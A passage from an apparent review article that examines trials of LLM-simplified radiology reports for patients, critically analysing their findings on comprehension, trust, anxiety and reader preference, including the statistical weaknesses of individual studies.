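The most consequential error was attributing the patient's headache to the meningioma, a link the original report had not established. Headaches are so common that many people with a meningioma would have them anyway. A patient who believed the rewrite might expect surgery to end the headaches and be disappointed if it didn't.

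The rewrite also described the blood supply to the brain as normal, because angiography, which images the blood vessels, had shown nothing unusual inside the skull. But open arteries on a scan don't prove that blood reaches all of the tissue, and this report listed an old stroke and damage to small vessels. The third inference was less serious: the rewrite described the thickened sinus lining as mild chronic inflammation, while the original had called it nonspecific.

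All three are steps a doctor might take when talking to a patient, which may be why experienced reviewers missed them. They may even have raised the ratings, because a reader who learns what is causing the headache has more reason to agree that they feel adequately informed, an item on the "overall impression" scale.

Horr and colleagues recommend that reviewers use explicit criteria, including whether the rewrite keeps the original's uncertainty and whether it states a cause that the original doesn't. This seems sensible, because in Lyu and colleagues' study a checklist revealed many more omissions, and it might also reveal more additions.

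### Adding a summary to the original report

In the Munich and Kiel trials, the rewrite replaced the original report, but Felix Busch, one of the Munich researchers, sees it as a possible extra service alongside the specialist report. A trial in Vermont came closer to testing that use.

Berigan, Short and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Model-Generated Radiology Report Summaries on Patient Comprehension*, divided 99 patients into four groups. All the patients could read their original report in the hospital's patient portal. The first group got nothing else, the second also got a summary by Google's Gemini, the third also got a report from Scanslated, a commercial product, and the fourth got both the summary and the Scanslated report. Alabed and colleagues cite the trial as an example of presenting the original report with hyperlinks that patients can explore.

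According to AuntMinnie's *Large language models help patients understand radiology reports*, patients' reported understanding differed between the groups (p = 0.04). Compared with the original report alone, the odds of a higher level of understanding were 3.09 times as high with Scanslated and 5.02 times as high with both Scanslated and Gemini's summary. AuntMinnie doesn't report a similar gain for the group that got only Gemini's summary. The groups did not differ significantly in how much patients needed to search online for the report's contents (p = 0.07).

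The gains were in the two groups that had the Scanslated report, although the headline attributes them to large language models. The better result for the combination might mean that Gemini's summary added something. But with only about 25 patients in each group, the difference might also be due to chance, and the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the summary alone.

Two of the eight authors, Ryan Short and Nicholas Befera, list Scanslated, Inc. as an affiliation. Random assignment limits how much researchers' hopes can influence the results, but they still choose which questions to ask and which comparisons to emphasise. A trial by people without ties to the company would therefore be more convincing.

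Staff edited 41 of the 51 Gemini summaries (80%) before patients saw them, usually to remove suggestions about prognosis, treatment or causes. By that standard, they would probably have deleted the Kiel rewrite's explanation of the headache, and might have deleted the remark about fluid around the heart in the Munich study. The Munich reviewers found inappropriate additions in only 3% of texts. The 2024 Gemini model was older than Llama 3.3, but much of the gap between 80% and 3% probably comes from differences in how much explanation the reviewers allowed.

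Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with cancer patients, published as *Provision of radiology reports simplified with large language models to patients with cancer*. Three clinicians first rated five models' rewrites of 50 CT reports, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did slightly better than the others. The researchers then gave each of 100 patients either the original report or a rewrite. Patients who received a rewrite reported a better understanding of their disease and more confidence about their condition. A few of the rewrites needed correction.

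Alabed and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found that only Berigan's and Gupta's teams had randomly assigned patients to an AI version or the standard report. The Munich trial appeared a week after the review's search ended, and its alternating assignment would not have counted as random anyway.

### Trust when readers don't know who wrote the text

The Kiel trial's higher score for tone and trust seems to contradict Berzolla and colleagues, whose 32 patients rated their trust in the rewrite at 4.09 on average and in the radiologist's report at 4.48. Berzolla's patients apparently knew which text came from AI and the people in Kiel did not, which would explain the difference. Anand and colleagues, who also concealed the source, found no significant loss of trust for simple fistulas. People seem to trust a plain text at least as much as a technical one until they learn that AI wrote it.

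That may well be true, but patients in Berzolla's and Anand's studies could compare the two versions, while each reader in Kiel saw only one. The Kiel score also doesn't measure trust alone, since polite wording can raise it.

None of these trials gave everyone the same rewrite and told a random half that AI wrote it, which would have shown how the label affects trust. Some readers who were not told may still have recognised ChatGPT's style, because many people had used it by 2025. A hospital could hardly keep its use of AI secret for long, so trust ratings from readers who were not told are a poor guide to how patients will react in routine care. These ratings are more useful as evidence about the wording.

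Trust in a text is warranted if it depends on how reliable the text is. Readers without medical training have little to judge by except how the text reads, and people tend to find a statement more believable when it is easy to take in. Horr and colleagues suggest that this ease, which psychologists call "processing fluency", may explain part of their result.

In one trial, the rewrite scored 1.2 points higher than the original report for tone and trust, even though the original was the authoritative document and the rewrite contained three unsupported conclusions. Readers could not notice the additions because each saw only one version. The sentence about the headache was probably as clear as the sentences around it.

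Some of the extra trust may still be useful. A patient who distrusts an accurate report because she can't follow it may ignore its advice, and a mostly accurate rewrite could correct that. But she might trust a rewrite with a serious error just as much. Researchers could test this by giving some readers a correct rewrite and others the same text with a planted mistake, such as the missing follow-up scan in the reassuring nodule rewrite. If both groups reported equal trust, the ratings would not show whether a rewrite was safe.

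### The missing comparison with a radiologist's own plain version

None of these trials compares the rewrite with a plain-language summary written by a radiologist, a comparison that Horr and colleagues call for. The trials show that patients rate an explanation written for them higher than a technical note written for someone else. They can't show that an LLM explains a scan as well as a doctor would, or better.

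One trial in Mainz separates the effect of plain wording from that of AI authorship, because ChatGPT wrote every text. In *Improving Patient Communication by Simplifying AI-Generated Dental Radiology Reports With ChatGPT*, Stephan, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT turn dentists' checkbox lists into technical X-ray reports. It then rewrote these twice, once to be easier for "a patient" and once for patients "of all educational backgrounds". The researchers picked one text of each kind and randomly assigned 100 patients to each.

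Patients rated both rewrites better than the technical version on clarity, tone and structure. Since the author was the same throughout, the difference must come from the wording and content. The two rewrites scored about the same, so the more inclusive request seems to have had little effect.

The scores are hard to trust because the researchers treat low ones as good, although the paper defines 1 as "do not agree at all" and 5 as "fully agree". For understanding the findings without help, the technical text averaged 3.1 and the rewrites 1.6 and 1.5. By the paper's definition, patients found the rewrites harder to understand. Perhaps the questionnaire followed German school grades, in which 1 is the best mark.

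A reversed scale doesn't explain every inconsistency in the paper. For one question about the technical text, the paper gives a median of 4 and a mean of 2.1, but if half the ratings are 4 or higher and none is below 1, the mean must be at least 2.5. The direction of the result is believable because it matches the other trials, but the size of the difference isn't usable.

Adding a radiologist's version to such a trial would not be technically difficult. Alabed and colleagues cite a 2013 study of reworded MRI reports, long before LLMs could do the rewording. The larger obstacle is probably the number of readers needed. A dozen per group may be enough to tell a plain text from a technical one, but two competent plain texts would differ much less, and detecting a small difference (*d* = 0.2) would require about 400 readers per group.

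## Tests of what readers actually understood

Patients can find a report clear and still misread it. To test understanding, researchers have to ask questions with known answers, which takes more work than collecting ratings, and only a few teams have done it. Readers in these studies usually did better with a rewrite than with the original, but the gains were mostly much smaller than the gains in how easy readers found the report to understand.

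### How researchers build a comprehension test

Clinicians first read the original report and agree on its key findings and the right follow-up, which become the answer key. Researchers then write questions about them, put the same questions to readers of both versions, and mark the answers against the key. For the invented lung nodule, one question might be:

> What should happen next?
>
> A. Nothing, because the scan was normal.
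>
> B. Another chest CT in 6 to 12 months.
>
> C. A biopsy this week.
>
> D. Surgery to remove the spot.

Someone who picks A may miss a scan they need, and someone who picks D will probably spend the week worrying. Both answers lose one mark, so the percentage correct doesn't show which mistake was more common.

The correct answers in such a test come from the original report. Many reports leave the next step to the referrer, though, so clinicians have to supply that answer. A reader can therefore understand the whole report and still get the follow-up wrong.

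The wording of the questions can favour one version. If a question mentions a "small spot", readers of the faithful rewrite can find the answer by looking for that phrase, and if it mentions a "nodule", readers of the original can do the same. If the text doesn't stay on the screen, the quiz partly tests memory. Readers can also answer some questions from common sense. A group that took the quiz without reading any report would show how many, but neither Alarifi's team nor Stephan's had one.

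Multiple-choice questions also reward guessing. If everyone who doesn't know the answer guesses at random:

> share correct = share who know + (1 − share who know) ÷ number of options

Suppose 40% of one group and 70% of another know the answer to a question with four options, and everyone else guesses at random. On average, 55% of the first group and 77.5% of the second will answer correctly, so a 30-point difference in knowledge becomes a 22.5-point difference in scores.

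Open questions make guessing harder, but someone has to judge the answers. The most thorough kind is "teach-back", where patients explain the result in their own words. The questioning in Maroncelli and colleagues' study came close to this. Sunshine and colleagues compared the main points patients gave with a radiologist's. A mismatch didn't always mean that the patient had misunderstood, since two radiologists might pick different main points from a long report.

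The researchers also compared each patient's written answer after reading the original report with her answer after reading the summary. They counted the second answer as an improvement in 23% of cases, either because it was closer to the radiologist's or because it had more relevant detail. A patient who understood the original report could therefore be counted as improving just by adding relevant detail to her second answer.

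### 2,000 adults and 20 reports

Chen and colleagues (2025, Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association) tested 2,000 US adults on 20 radiology reports. Clinicians had already determined the key findings and the right follow-up for each report.

| Share of correct answers | Original | Rewrite | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key findings | 58.0% | 68.0% | 10.0 points |
| Follow-up | 58.4% | 64.5% | 6.1 points |

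If a gain of ten percentage points carried over to a hospital that sends out 100,000 reports a year, about 10,000 more patients would know what their scan showed.

After people had read the rewrite, 32.0% of their answers on the key findings and 35.5% on the follow-up were still wrong. Patients need to get both right, and at most 64.5% can have done so. The figure could be as low as 32.5% if nobody got both wrong. A hospital can't assume that a patient who has read a plain version knows what to do next.

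The smaller gain was on follow-up, which arguably matters more for safety. Serna and colleagues found their clearest gain there, but they used only lung screening reports, which usually end with a standard recommendation that a model can easily carry over. In a wider range of original reports, the next step may be harder to find or missing.

Older and less educated readers gained more than others in Chen and colleagues' study, so the average understates the benefit to the people who most need help. A study of young graduates would therefore probably find a smaller effect.

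People were more confident and less anxious with the rewrites, but 60.0% preferred the original report. A hospital that went by preference alone would have chosen the version people understood less well. In contrast, patients chose the rewrite in 63.3% of the evaluations collected by Magni and colleagues.

### 803 online workers and one brain MRI report

Alarifi and colleagues found a much smaller gain. They recruited 803 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for money, and paid $0.25 to each person who finished. Survey software randomly gave 402 people the original report of a man's brain MRI, which included images of the veins, and 401 people ChatGPT 5.2's rewrite of it. Participants took the quiz and rated their anxiety, then took tests of health literacy and familiarity with radiology terms.

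Readers of the rewrite averaged 5.78 out of 7 on the quiz, and readers of the original averaged 5.61. The difference is about one extra correct answer for every six readers.

Even this small gain is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.007 suggests. That value comes from a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the order of the scores. An ordinary *t*-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.09 and a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.02 to 0.36. The two tests compare different things, so both can be correct, but a robust difference would usually be significant in both.

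The trial was also rather small for detecting an effect of this size. The researchers would have needed about 1,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.12. They justified their sample size with a formula that gives a minimum of 384 people, but that formula is meant for estimating a percentage in a survey, not for comparing two groups.

The most obvious explanation for the small gain is the ceiling effect, since readers of the original already got 80% of the marks.

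The sample makes this more likely. About 92% of participants had a degree, including 10.3% with a health-related one, and both groups averaged just over 9 out of 10 for familiarity with radiology terms. Most participants were in their thirties, and three-quarters were men. Going by Chen and colleagues' results, rewrites help younger and more educated people least.

These graduates scored surprisingly low on the health literacy test, which measures how well people read medical material. Only 27.3% reached the "adequate" level, while 63.4% were "marginal" and 9.3% "inadequate". Some participants may have overstated their education, or they may have hurried through the 36-item test because it paid only $0.25.

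People who rush and click at random do equally badly with both texts, which makes any real effect look smaller. If a quarter of each group had done this, a true gain of 0.23 among the attentive readers would have shown up as 0.17. The paper describes no attention checks, so the actual number is unknown. The average quiz score of 80% suggests that most people were at least reading the questions, so carelessness probably isn't the main reason for the small gain.

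The trial also used a single report, a limitation that more participants wouldn't have fixed. A brain MRI report with an unusually clear conclusion would leave little for a rewrite to improve, while a worse-written one might have given a much larger gain.

### Larger gains in Mainz

In Mainz, Stephan and colleagues gave their readers a multiple-choice quiz after the ratings. The gains for the two radiology reports were far larger than in the American studies:

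| Share of correct answers | Original | Rewrite | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT report | 68.8% | 87.9% | 19.1 points |
| MRI report | 53.7% | 80.3% | 26.6 points |

These are shares of answers, not of people, because the researchers again counted every answer as a separate data point. Between 40 and 48 people completed the quiz for each version. The paper describes five questions per document in one place and four in another, and the number of answers is consistent with four.

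Readers of the MRI rewrite did significantly better on two of the four questions, and so did readers of the CT rewrite. With so few questions, the gains could have been half as large, or larger, if the researchers had asked about other details.

As with the ratings, fewer people finished the quiz for the CT rewrite (68%) than for the original (86%). If the people who dropped out were the ones who struggled, the rewrite group's average score of 87.9% is too high. But if dropouts from the original group would have scored the same as those who finished, dropouts from the rewrite group would have had to average about 29% to erase the whole gain. That seems unlikely, since guessing among four options would average 25%.

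The rewrites were probably better than many that patients would get. The researchers had ChatGPT simplify each document ten times, checked every version against a list of the original's content and found nothing missing. Their prompts asked for a reading age of 11 to 12 and told the model to keep all relevant information, whereas the prompt in Alarifi and colleagues' trial was one plain question.

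The researchers didn't record education or health literacy, so it's unclear whether the people in Mainz had more to gain than the Americans. The Mainz readers started from about the same level as Chen and colleagues' readers on the MRI report and from a higher level on the CT report, yet gained about twice as much or more on both. Chen and colleagues' 20 reports are a better guide to what would happen across a hospital, but the Mainz results show that some rewrites can do much better than the average.

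Tested comprehension also rose in the clinical study with 800 patients, so the results are fairly consistent in direction and differ mainly in the size of the effect.

### Why ratings rise more than test scores

Ratings and quiz scores have different scales, so the raw gains can't be compared directly. One rough solution is to ask how much of the possible improvement each rewrite achieved:

> share of possible improvement = (rewrite − original) ÷ (maximum − original)

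If readers of the original get 60% right and readers of the rewrite get 80%, the rewrite has achieved half of the possible improvement.

| Study | What it measured | Original | Rewrite | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine and colleagues | Confident of understanding | 31 of 118 responses | 116 of 118 responses | 98% |
| Proff and colleagues, GPT-4o | Rated understandability | 1.5 out of 5 | 4.4 out of 5 | 83% |
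| Alabed and colleagues, pooled | Rated understandability | 2.16 out of 5 | 4.04 out of 5 | 66% |
| Stephan and colleagues, CT | Quiz | 68.8% | 87.9% | 61% |
| Stephan and colleagues, MRI | Quiz | 53.7% | 80.3% | 57% |
| Sunshine and colleagues | Main point matched the radiologist's | 71 of 119 responses | 88 of 119 responses | 35% |
| Chen and colleagues | Key findings | 58.0% | 68.0% | 24% |
| Chen and colleagues | Follow-up | 58.4% | 64.5% | 15% |
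| Alarifi and colleagues | Quiz | 5.61 out of 7 | 5.78 out of 7 | 12% |

Every rating improved more than any test score. The comparison is crude, since moving from 2 to 4 on a rating scale isn't equivalent to getting more answers right, but it helps rule out some explanations.

A ceiling effect can't account for the whole gap. Chen and colleagues' readers got more than 40% of the answers wrong with the original reports, yet the rewrites achieved only 15% to 24% of the possible improvement. Alarifi and colleagues' readers had less room to improve and achieved a smaller share of the possible improvement. The questions that people still get wrong when their scores are high may be the hardest ones, which would explain part of this, but Chen and colleagues' readers didn't start with high scores.

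Random guessing doesn't explain it either. Guessing narrows the gap between the two versions' percentages of correct answers, but it reduces the share of wrong answers by the same factor for both, so the last column stays the same.

Differences among the reports and among the readers certainly matter. Results from the Mainz quizzes come close to the pooled ratings, so large gains in tested comprehension are possible. Nobody has tested Proff and colleagues' readers with Chen and colleagues' quiz, or people in Mainz on the brain MRI from the American trial. The gap would probably be smaller if all the studies had used the same reports.

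Comparing the two versions leads readers to inflate some of their ratings, but in Horr and colleagues' trial each reader saw only one version, and clarity ratings were still much higher for the rewritten reports (*d* = 1.79).

A plain text may make people feel they understand more than they do. Sunshine and colleagues offer the most direct evidence, because they measured both confidence and agreement with the radiologist in the same four patients, using the same 30 reports. Confidence rose much more than agreement. Differences between reports or readers can't explain that gap, but the strictness of the marking may have contributed to it.

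Stephan and colleagues cite reviews of informed consent outside radiology in which patients believed they understood the forms but struggled with key points about risks and procedures. The problem is therefore not peculiar to AI, and patients might well overestimate how much they understand of a plain text written by a doctor.

Understanding can improve while confident mistakes become more common. In Sunshine and colleagues' study, patients were confident in nearly all their responses about the summaries, but about a quarter of their answers didn't match the radiologist's. At least 24% of responses must therefore have been both confident and mismatched. With the original reports, patients were confident in only 26% of responses, and 40% of answers didn't match. If confidence were unrelated to whether answers matched, about 10% of responses would have been both confident and mismatched.

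Patients who know they are confused will probably ask someone, but those who are confidently wrong have no reason to ask and may skip a scan or turn up expecting the wrong treatment. Researchers could easily measure this false confidence by asking "How sure are you?" after each quiz question and reporting how many wrong answers people were sure of. Chen and colleagues found that confidence rose along with scores, but an average can't show whether the people who answered correctly were the ones who became more confident.

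### Does better understanding make patients calmer?

Chen and colleagues found lower anxiety with the rewrites, but Alarifi and colleagues found no difference. In the Alarifi trial, anxiety averaged 3.24 for the rewrite and 3.23 for the original on a scale of 1 to 5. With about 400 people in each group, this is good evidence that the rewrite didn't reduce anxiety by much more than a tenth of a point.

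Alarifi and colleagues argue that understanding can make anxiety worse, which they call the "paradox of clarity". In their view, technical language can protect patients, because someone who learns that she has a lesion, but not that it is harmless, may feel worse than someone who couldn't follow the report. Readers with higher quiz scores were slightly more anxious (a correlation of 0.18), and so were those with higher health literacy (0.28). These readers should have been the calmest if confusion caused most of the anxiety.

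The correlations between quiz scores and anxiety don't show that understanding a report makes people more anxious, although that is plausible. They compare different people, and people who read carefully may also worry more. Careless participants could produce the same pattern, because someone who clicks at random will score badly on the quiz and average about 3 for anxiety, while attentive readers may report slightly more anxiety.

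The randomised comparison can't show whether better understanding causes anxiety, because the rewrite raised quiz scores by only 0.12 standard deviations. Even if the correlation of 0.18 were entirely causal, anxiety would have risen by 0.12 × 0.18, or about 0.02 standard deviations, which is far too little to detect. Researchers would need to measure anxiety after a rewrite that improves understanding a lot. Stephan and colleagues tested such rewrites in Mainz but didn't measure anxiety.

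In *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured anxiety in 100 patients in Xiamen, China, who had previously been in hospital with a heart attack or heart failure. The patients filled in a six-question version of an established anxiety questionnaire after a follow-up heart ultrasound, again after reading the conventional report on their own scan, and again after reading a rewrite by the model DeepSeek-V3.2. Anxiety rose significantly after the conventional report and fell significantly after the rewrite.

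Everyone got the two texts in the same order, so the fall may be partly due to the initial shock wearing off. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't infer cause and effect. They say a control group wasn't feasible because withholding the conventional report would have been unethical. But they could have given everyone that report and asked a random half to fill in the questionnaire again before reading the rewrite. Any extra fall among the others, who would have read the rewrite before answering again, would then have been due to the rewrite.

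These rewrites also did more than simplify. The model had each patient's medical history and an earlier scan, so it could explain what had changed and answer likely concerns. A clinician then checked the text. For someone with heart failure, "your heart is pumping about as well as last time" is probably more comforting than a good definition of ejection fraction. In the brain MRI trial, ChatGPT had only one report to work from and couldn't offer this kind of explanation, which may be one reason the results differed. Sun and colleagues also say their reports improved understanding, but they only asked patients how helpful the text was and didn't test what they understood.

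Some reports may cause little anxiety for a rewrite to relieve. *Evolution of universal review and disclosure of MRI reports to research participants*, a study from before LLMs, looked at research volunteers who had received their own MRI reports. Their average anxiety was 15 on a scale from 0 to 100, significantly lower than researchers and ethics board members had predicted. The volunteers were also more confident than predicted that they could understand the reports. Research volunteers are not patients waiting to hear about cancer, but doctors may overestimate how frightening an ordinary report is.

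The most important comparison is between harmless and serious findings, and an average over all reports hides it. Serna and colleagues reported their three scans separately, and anxiety fell even for the one that was highly suspicious for cancer. Whether that is a good outcome depends on whether the calmer readers also knew they needed prompt follow-up. To find out, a study would have to look at each person's anxiety and quiz answers together.

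## Which version readers prefer

Readers don't always prefer the version they understand best. In Chen and colleagues' study, readers answered more questions correctly with the rewrite, but 60.0% preferred the original report. In Magni and colleagues' study in Milan, patients chose the rewrite in 63.3% of comparisons. Both majorities were modest, and the two groups may have been deciding different things.

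### Ten pairs of breast reports

Three breast radiologists selected ten reports from one Milan hospital, five on mammograms and five on ultrasound scans. Each set of five had one report from each BI-RADS category (1 to 5). GPT-4 rewrote every report once, in Italian, with the prompt "This is a medical report. Could you simplify it using 50 words?" The word limit kept the questionnaire short, but it also makes these rewrites unusually short.

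Between March and July 2024, posters in the waiting areas of two breast clinics invited patients to ask for the questionnaire. It was completed by 314 people, 95% of them women. They rated both texts in a pair without knowing who had written which, then chose one. The 2,965 choices average 9.4 per person, so most people must have judged all ten pairs. The reports described other people's scans. Because participants had to ask for the questionnaire, they may have been more comfortable with reading than the average patient.

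They were about as likely to choose the rewrite for a suspicious scan as for a normal one:

| BI-RADS category | Choices | Share for the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 602 | 64.8% |
| 2 (benign) | 604 | 63.6% |
| 3 (probably benign) | 592 | 61.3% |
| 4 (suspicious) | 587 | 64.2% |
| 5 (highly suspicious) | 580 | 62.4% |

The differences are no larger than chance would produce. This is a little surprising, because one might expect people to want the doctor's own words when a scan suggests cancer, and perhaps they would if the scan were their own.

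### How many opinions are in 2,965 choices?

If all the choices were independent, the 63.3% would have a 95% margin of error of about ±1.7 percentage points. But most people made about ten choices each, so the formula for repeated ratings from the same person applies here too. If the correlation between two choices by the same person is 0.3:

> 2,965 ÷ (1 + 8.44 × 0.3) ≈ 840 independent choices

The 0.3 is an assumption, because Magni and colleagues don't report the correlation. The table shows how much it matters.

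| Correlation between one person's choices | Equivalent independent choices | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,965 | ±1.7 points |
| 0.3 | about 840 | ±3.3 points |
| 1 | 314 | ±5.3 points |

Even in the extreme case, where everyone always chooses the same kind of text, the majority for the rewrite survives.

The correlation would also help interpret the 63.3%, which is a share of choices, not of people. Nearly everyone may have chosen the rewrite about six times in ten, depending on the report, in which case a hospital would need to find out which reports not to rewrite. Or 63% of patients may have chosen it every time and the rest never, in which case the hospital could ask each patient once which version she prefers and always provide that version.

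Having only ten pairs also limits precision, and adding more patients wouldn't help. If the rewrite's share varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average for ten pairs could be six or seven points away from the average for breast reports in general. The regression doesn't allow for this because it accounts for clustering by clinic, patient and type of scan, but not by pair.

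The pairs probably varied less than that in practice, since the five categories came out within 3.5 points of each other. A bigger worry is that all ten pairs came from one hospital and one model and had the same 50-word limit. A result that is stable across the ten could still change with a 250-word rewrite of a cancer CT.

Preferences varied more with age than with diagnosis. Patients under 30 chose the rewrite in 46% of comparisons, and older patients in 66%. The gap is too large to be due to chance, even with a correlation of 0.3. But 40 of the 46 patients under 30 came from the European Institute of Oncology, the smaller of the two groups, so the gap could be due to the clinic as much as to age. The regression didn't include age.

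The figures for the oldest patients contain a mistake. Magni and colleagues list seven participants over 80 and attribute 154 choices to them, but seven people judging ten pairs each can make at most 70. Several groups between 55 and 75 have fewer than ten choices per person, so some of their answers were probably entered in the wrong row. The under-30 groups have almost exactly ten choices per person, so their figures look correct.

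### What doctors chose for themselves and for patients

Before the patients saw the texts, 20 physicians judged the same ten pairs. Ten of the physicians were breast radiologists, and the others came from fields such as oncology, pathology and family medicine. They preferred the original for themselves in 74% of their 200 judgements, but picked the rewrite as better for patients in 81%. In at least 55% of the judgements, therefore, the physician must have preferred the original but considered the rewrite better for patients.

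Because doctors and patients use reports differently, the same person can prefer one version for doctors and the other for patients. The question "Which do you prefer?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who will use the text.

Physicians chose the rewrite for patients more often than patients chose it themselves (81% against 63%). Part of the gap may come from the wording of the physicians' question, which Magni and colleagues describe in one place as asking which text was "more understandable for patients" and in another as asking which was "better". A doctor could find the rewrite more understandable and still expect some patients to prefer the original.

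The doctors also rated the rewrites at least "correct" in only 72% of judgements and potentially misleading in 10.5%. They found no major errors, such as naming the wrong breast. The researchers don't report changing the texts before patients saw them, so patients may have chosen some rewrites that a doctor had marked as potentially misleading. The published figures don't show how often this happened, because they don't link the doctors' concerns to the patients' choices for each pair.

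### Why a rating doesn't explain a choice

Patients gave the rewrites higher marks on all three scales. The averages here come from the published counts of each score:

| | Original, rated 4 or 5 | Rewrite, rated 4 or 5 | Original, average | Rewrite, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 43.4% | 70.0% | 3.26 | 3.81 |
| Comprehensibility | 40.4% | 68.1% | 3.20 | 3.78 |
| Empathy | 33.7% | 51.2% | 3.00 | 3.48 |

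The gap for comprehensibility is under 0.6 points, less than a third of the 2.00 points that Alabed and colleagues found across studies. It is smaller mostly because these patients found the original reports much clearer than lay readers usually do. Breast reports may be easier than most, or women who have regular mammograms may have learned the vocabulary. The 50-word limit may also have left GPT-4 with little room to explain anything. A modest majority for the rewrite is roughly what one would expect when both texts are fairly readable.

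Magni and colleagues then used logistic regression to test which ratings were associated with choosing the rewrite. They compared each score with a score of 1 on the same scale and adjusted for the other ratings and for education. Patients who gave the rewrite a 4 for comprehensibility had 1.87 times the odds of choosing it (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.23). Those who gave the original a 4 had 0.45 times the odds of choosing the rewrite (0.29 to 0.69). For a patient otherwise equally likely to choose either text, the first ratio would raise the chance of choosing the rewrite from 50% to 65%, and the second would lower it to 31%.

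Patients' ratings of the rewrite's simplicity did not clearly predict which version they preferred once the model included the other ratings. Giving the rewrite a 4 for empathy had a borderline association with choosing it (odds ratio 1.63, p = 0.051). Higher empathy scores for the original were associated with lower odds of choosing the rewrite, 38% lower for a score of 3 and 42% lower for a score of 4, but a score of 5 had no significant effect.

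The regression can't show that patients chose the rewrite because they understood it, since the same person gave both the rating and the choice within minutes. Anyone who likes a text for some other reason will tend to rate it higher on everything, and anyone who has just rated text A above text B may feel obliged to choose A.

An invented example shows how strongly comprehensibility ratings can be associated with preference even when comprehensibility doesn't affect the choice. Suppose 100 readers choose purely by length. Sixty pick the rewrite because it is short, and 45 of them, pleased with it, also rate it highly for comprehensibility. Of the 40 who pick the original, 20 rate the rewrite highly. The odds of choosing the rewrite are 45 ÷ 20, or 2.25, among readers who rated it highly and 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75, among the rest. The odds ratio is therefore 3, larger than any in the Milan data.

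The same objection applies to empathy. Magni and colleagues take the result for the original reports as a sign that the "human component" still matters to patients, but the patients didn't know which text a human had written. They may simply have been more likely to choose a text they found warm, whoever wrote it. To learn what drives the choice, researchers would have to change one feature at a time, for example by giving a random half of the patients a warm rewrite and the other half a neutral one with the same content and length.

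The odds of choosing the rewrite also seemed to rise with education. For people with postgraduate studies, they were 1.72 times the odds for people with only primary schooling. None of these results was statistically significant, and the analysis was unlikely to find significance because the primary-schooling comparison group had only four people.

### Why Chen's participants may have chosen the original

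Chen and colleagues studied American adults and used a different set of reports, 20 instead of the ten from Milan. Because the studies differ in so many ways, any explanation of the opposite result is partly conjecture, though some explanations have more support than others.

What readers are asked to do with the texts may affect which one they prefer. The Milan patients chose just after rating simplicity, comprehensibility and empathy, which are the strengths of a plain text. They were not asked to rate completeness or reliability. Chen and colleagues' participants had to identify key findings and the right follow-up, and readers thinking about such details may prefer the text that has more of them. The Milan physicians' choices show that a change of purpose can reverse a preference for the same texts.

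Some people in Milan may have chosen the 50-word text only because it was quick to read, but people with a serious illness may want a longer one. In *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging*, Ribeiro, Husson and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to turn CT reports from the Royal Marsden, a cancer hospital in London, into both a short summary and a full-length rewrite. Three public representatives with experience of imaging research compared the versions for 20 reports and preferred the full-length one.

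The representatives may have preferred the full-length version at least partly for its plainer wording. Its prompt asked for simple language that a patient with no medical background could follow, while the prompt for the summary asked for "professional language". Among the study's radiologists, those reading lung reports favoured the summaries, and those reading bowel cancer reports favoured the full-length versions.

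Some readers might also dislike a text because they know an AI wrote it. Magni and colleagues concealed who wrote each text, which should have limited this effect in their Milan study. If Chen and colleagues' participants knew which version came from a model, some may have chosen the original for that reason.

Reading both versions may also make people notice what the plain one leaves out. This might explain why support for rewrites looks weaker when people choose between two texts than when they rate only one, as in Horr and colleagues' trial. It doesn't explain why the Milan and American studies had different results, since anyone choosing between two versions has presumably seen both.

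Some people may want the official document. *Developing patient-friendly genetic and genomic test reports* (2014) suggests, though not as a finding, that patients with more education or higher health literacy may find a plain version less credible or not detailed enough for their needs. That paper concerns laboratory tests. In the Milan data, however, better-educated patients were, if anything, keener on the rewrite.

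People who have to choose one version have another reason to pick the original, even if they find it hard to read. They can show the original to another doctor, look up its terms or paste it into a chatbot for a new rewrite, but if they keep only the rewrite, they can't recover what it left out. Readers who take "Which do you prefer?" to mean "Which would you keep if you had to give one up?" may sensibly choose the text they understand less well. This explanation seems at least as plausible as distrust of AI. A study could easily test it by randomly assigning half its participants to say which version they would rather read and the other half to say which they would rather keep.

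### Wanting both

Most hospitals don't have to make patients choose between the original report and the rewrite. Sunshine and colleagues gave their four patients the option of having both, and the patients chose it in most of their responses. Alabed and colleagues write that patients want to see the two side by side so that they can cross-check them and get second opinions.

The evidence they cite supports this claim only indirectly. In one of their two sources, *A co-designed patient reported experience measure*, Lockwood and Mitchell (2025) worked with 28 members of the public in Kent and Medway to develop a questionnaire about receiving X-ray results. The panel discussed the subject in focus groups, and 24 members then rated how important each draft question was. They gave high ratings to questions about plain English summaries and about seeing the full report, which could help patients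 make decisions and seek a second opinion.

So the panel cared about both kinds of text. But they were rating questions for a survey, not saying what they would like to receive, and they did not see an original next to a rewrite. In the focus groups, help with making decisions came up 15 times, while a second opinion came up only once.

Ribeiro and colleagues came closer to measuring preference by asking their three representatives whether they would like access to each version. Lower scores meant more interest. After averaging across the three people, the median score was 1.00 for the full-length rewrite and 1.33 for both the summary and the original. If 1 meant yes and 2 meant no, which seems likely, all three usually wanted the full-length rewrite, and two of the three usually wanted each of the others.

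The original tied with the summary even though the representatives had rated it much less accessible and readable for patients, with a median of 1.67 out of 5 against 4.33. One said they would choose to see the original but would need the consultant to go through it with them. These three people had worked on imaging research, so their answers can't be generalized to all cancer patients, but they show that a readability rating can be a poor predictor of which version someone wants.

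Their comments also suggest that no single version may suit everyone, even within one household. One representative wrote, "I want to read the full report and my husband the summary report". She also said her choice would depend on what she wanted to know at the time. A study that records each person's preference once and averages the results will miss these differences.

Reviews of older formats, many from before LLMs, also support adding a plain-language summary to the report. According to van der Mee, Ottenheijm and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of different radiology report formats on patient information processing*, people were more satisfied with reports that came with a lay summary and found them more useful. But satisfaction also rose when the whole report was in lay language, so the review doesn't show that adding a summary is better than writing the report itself in lay language.

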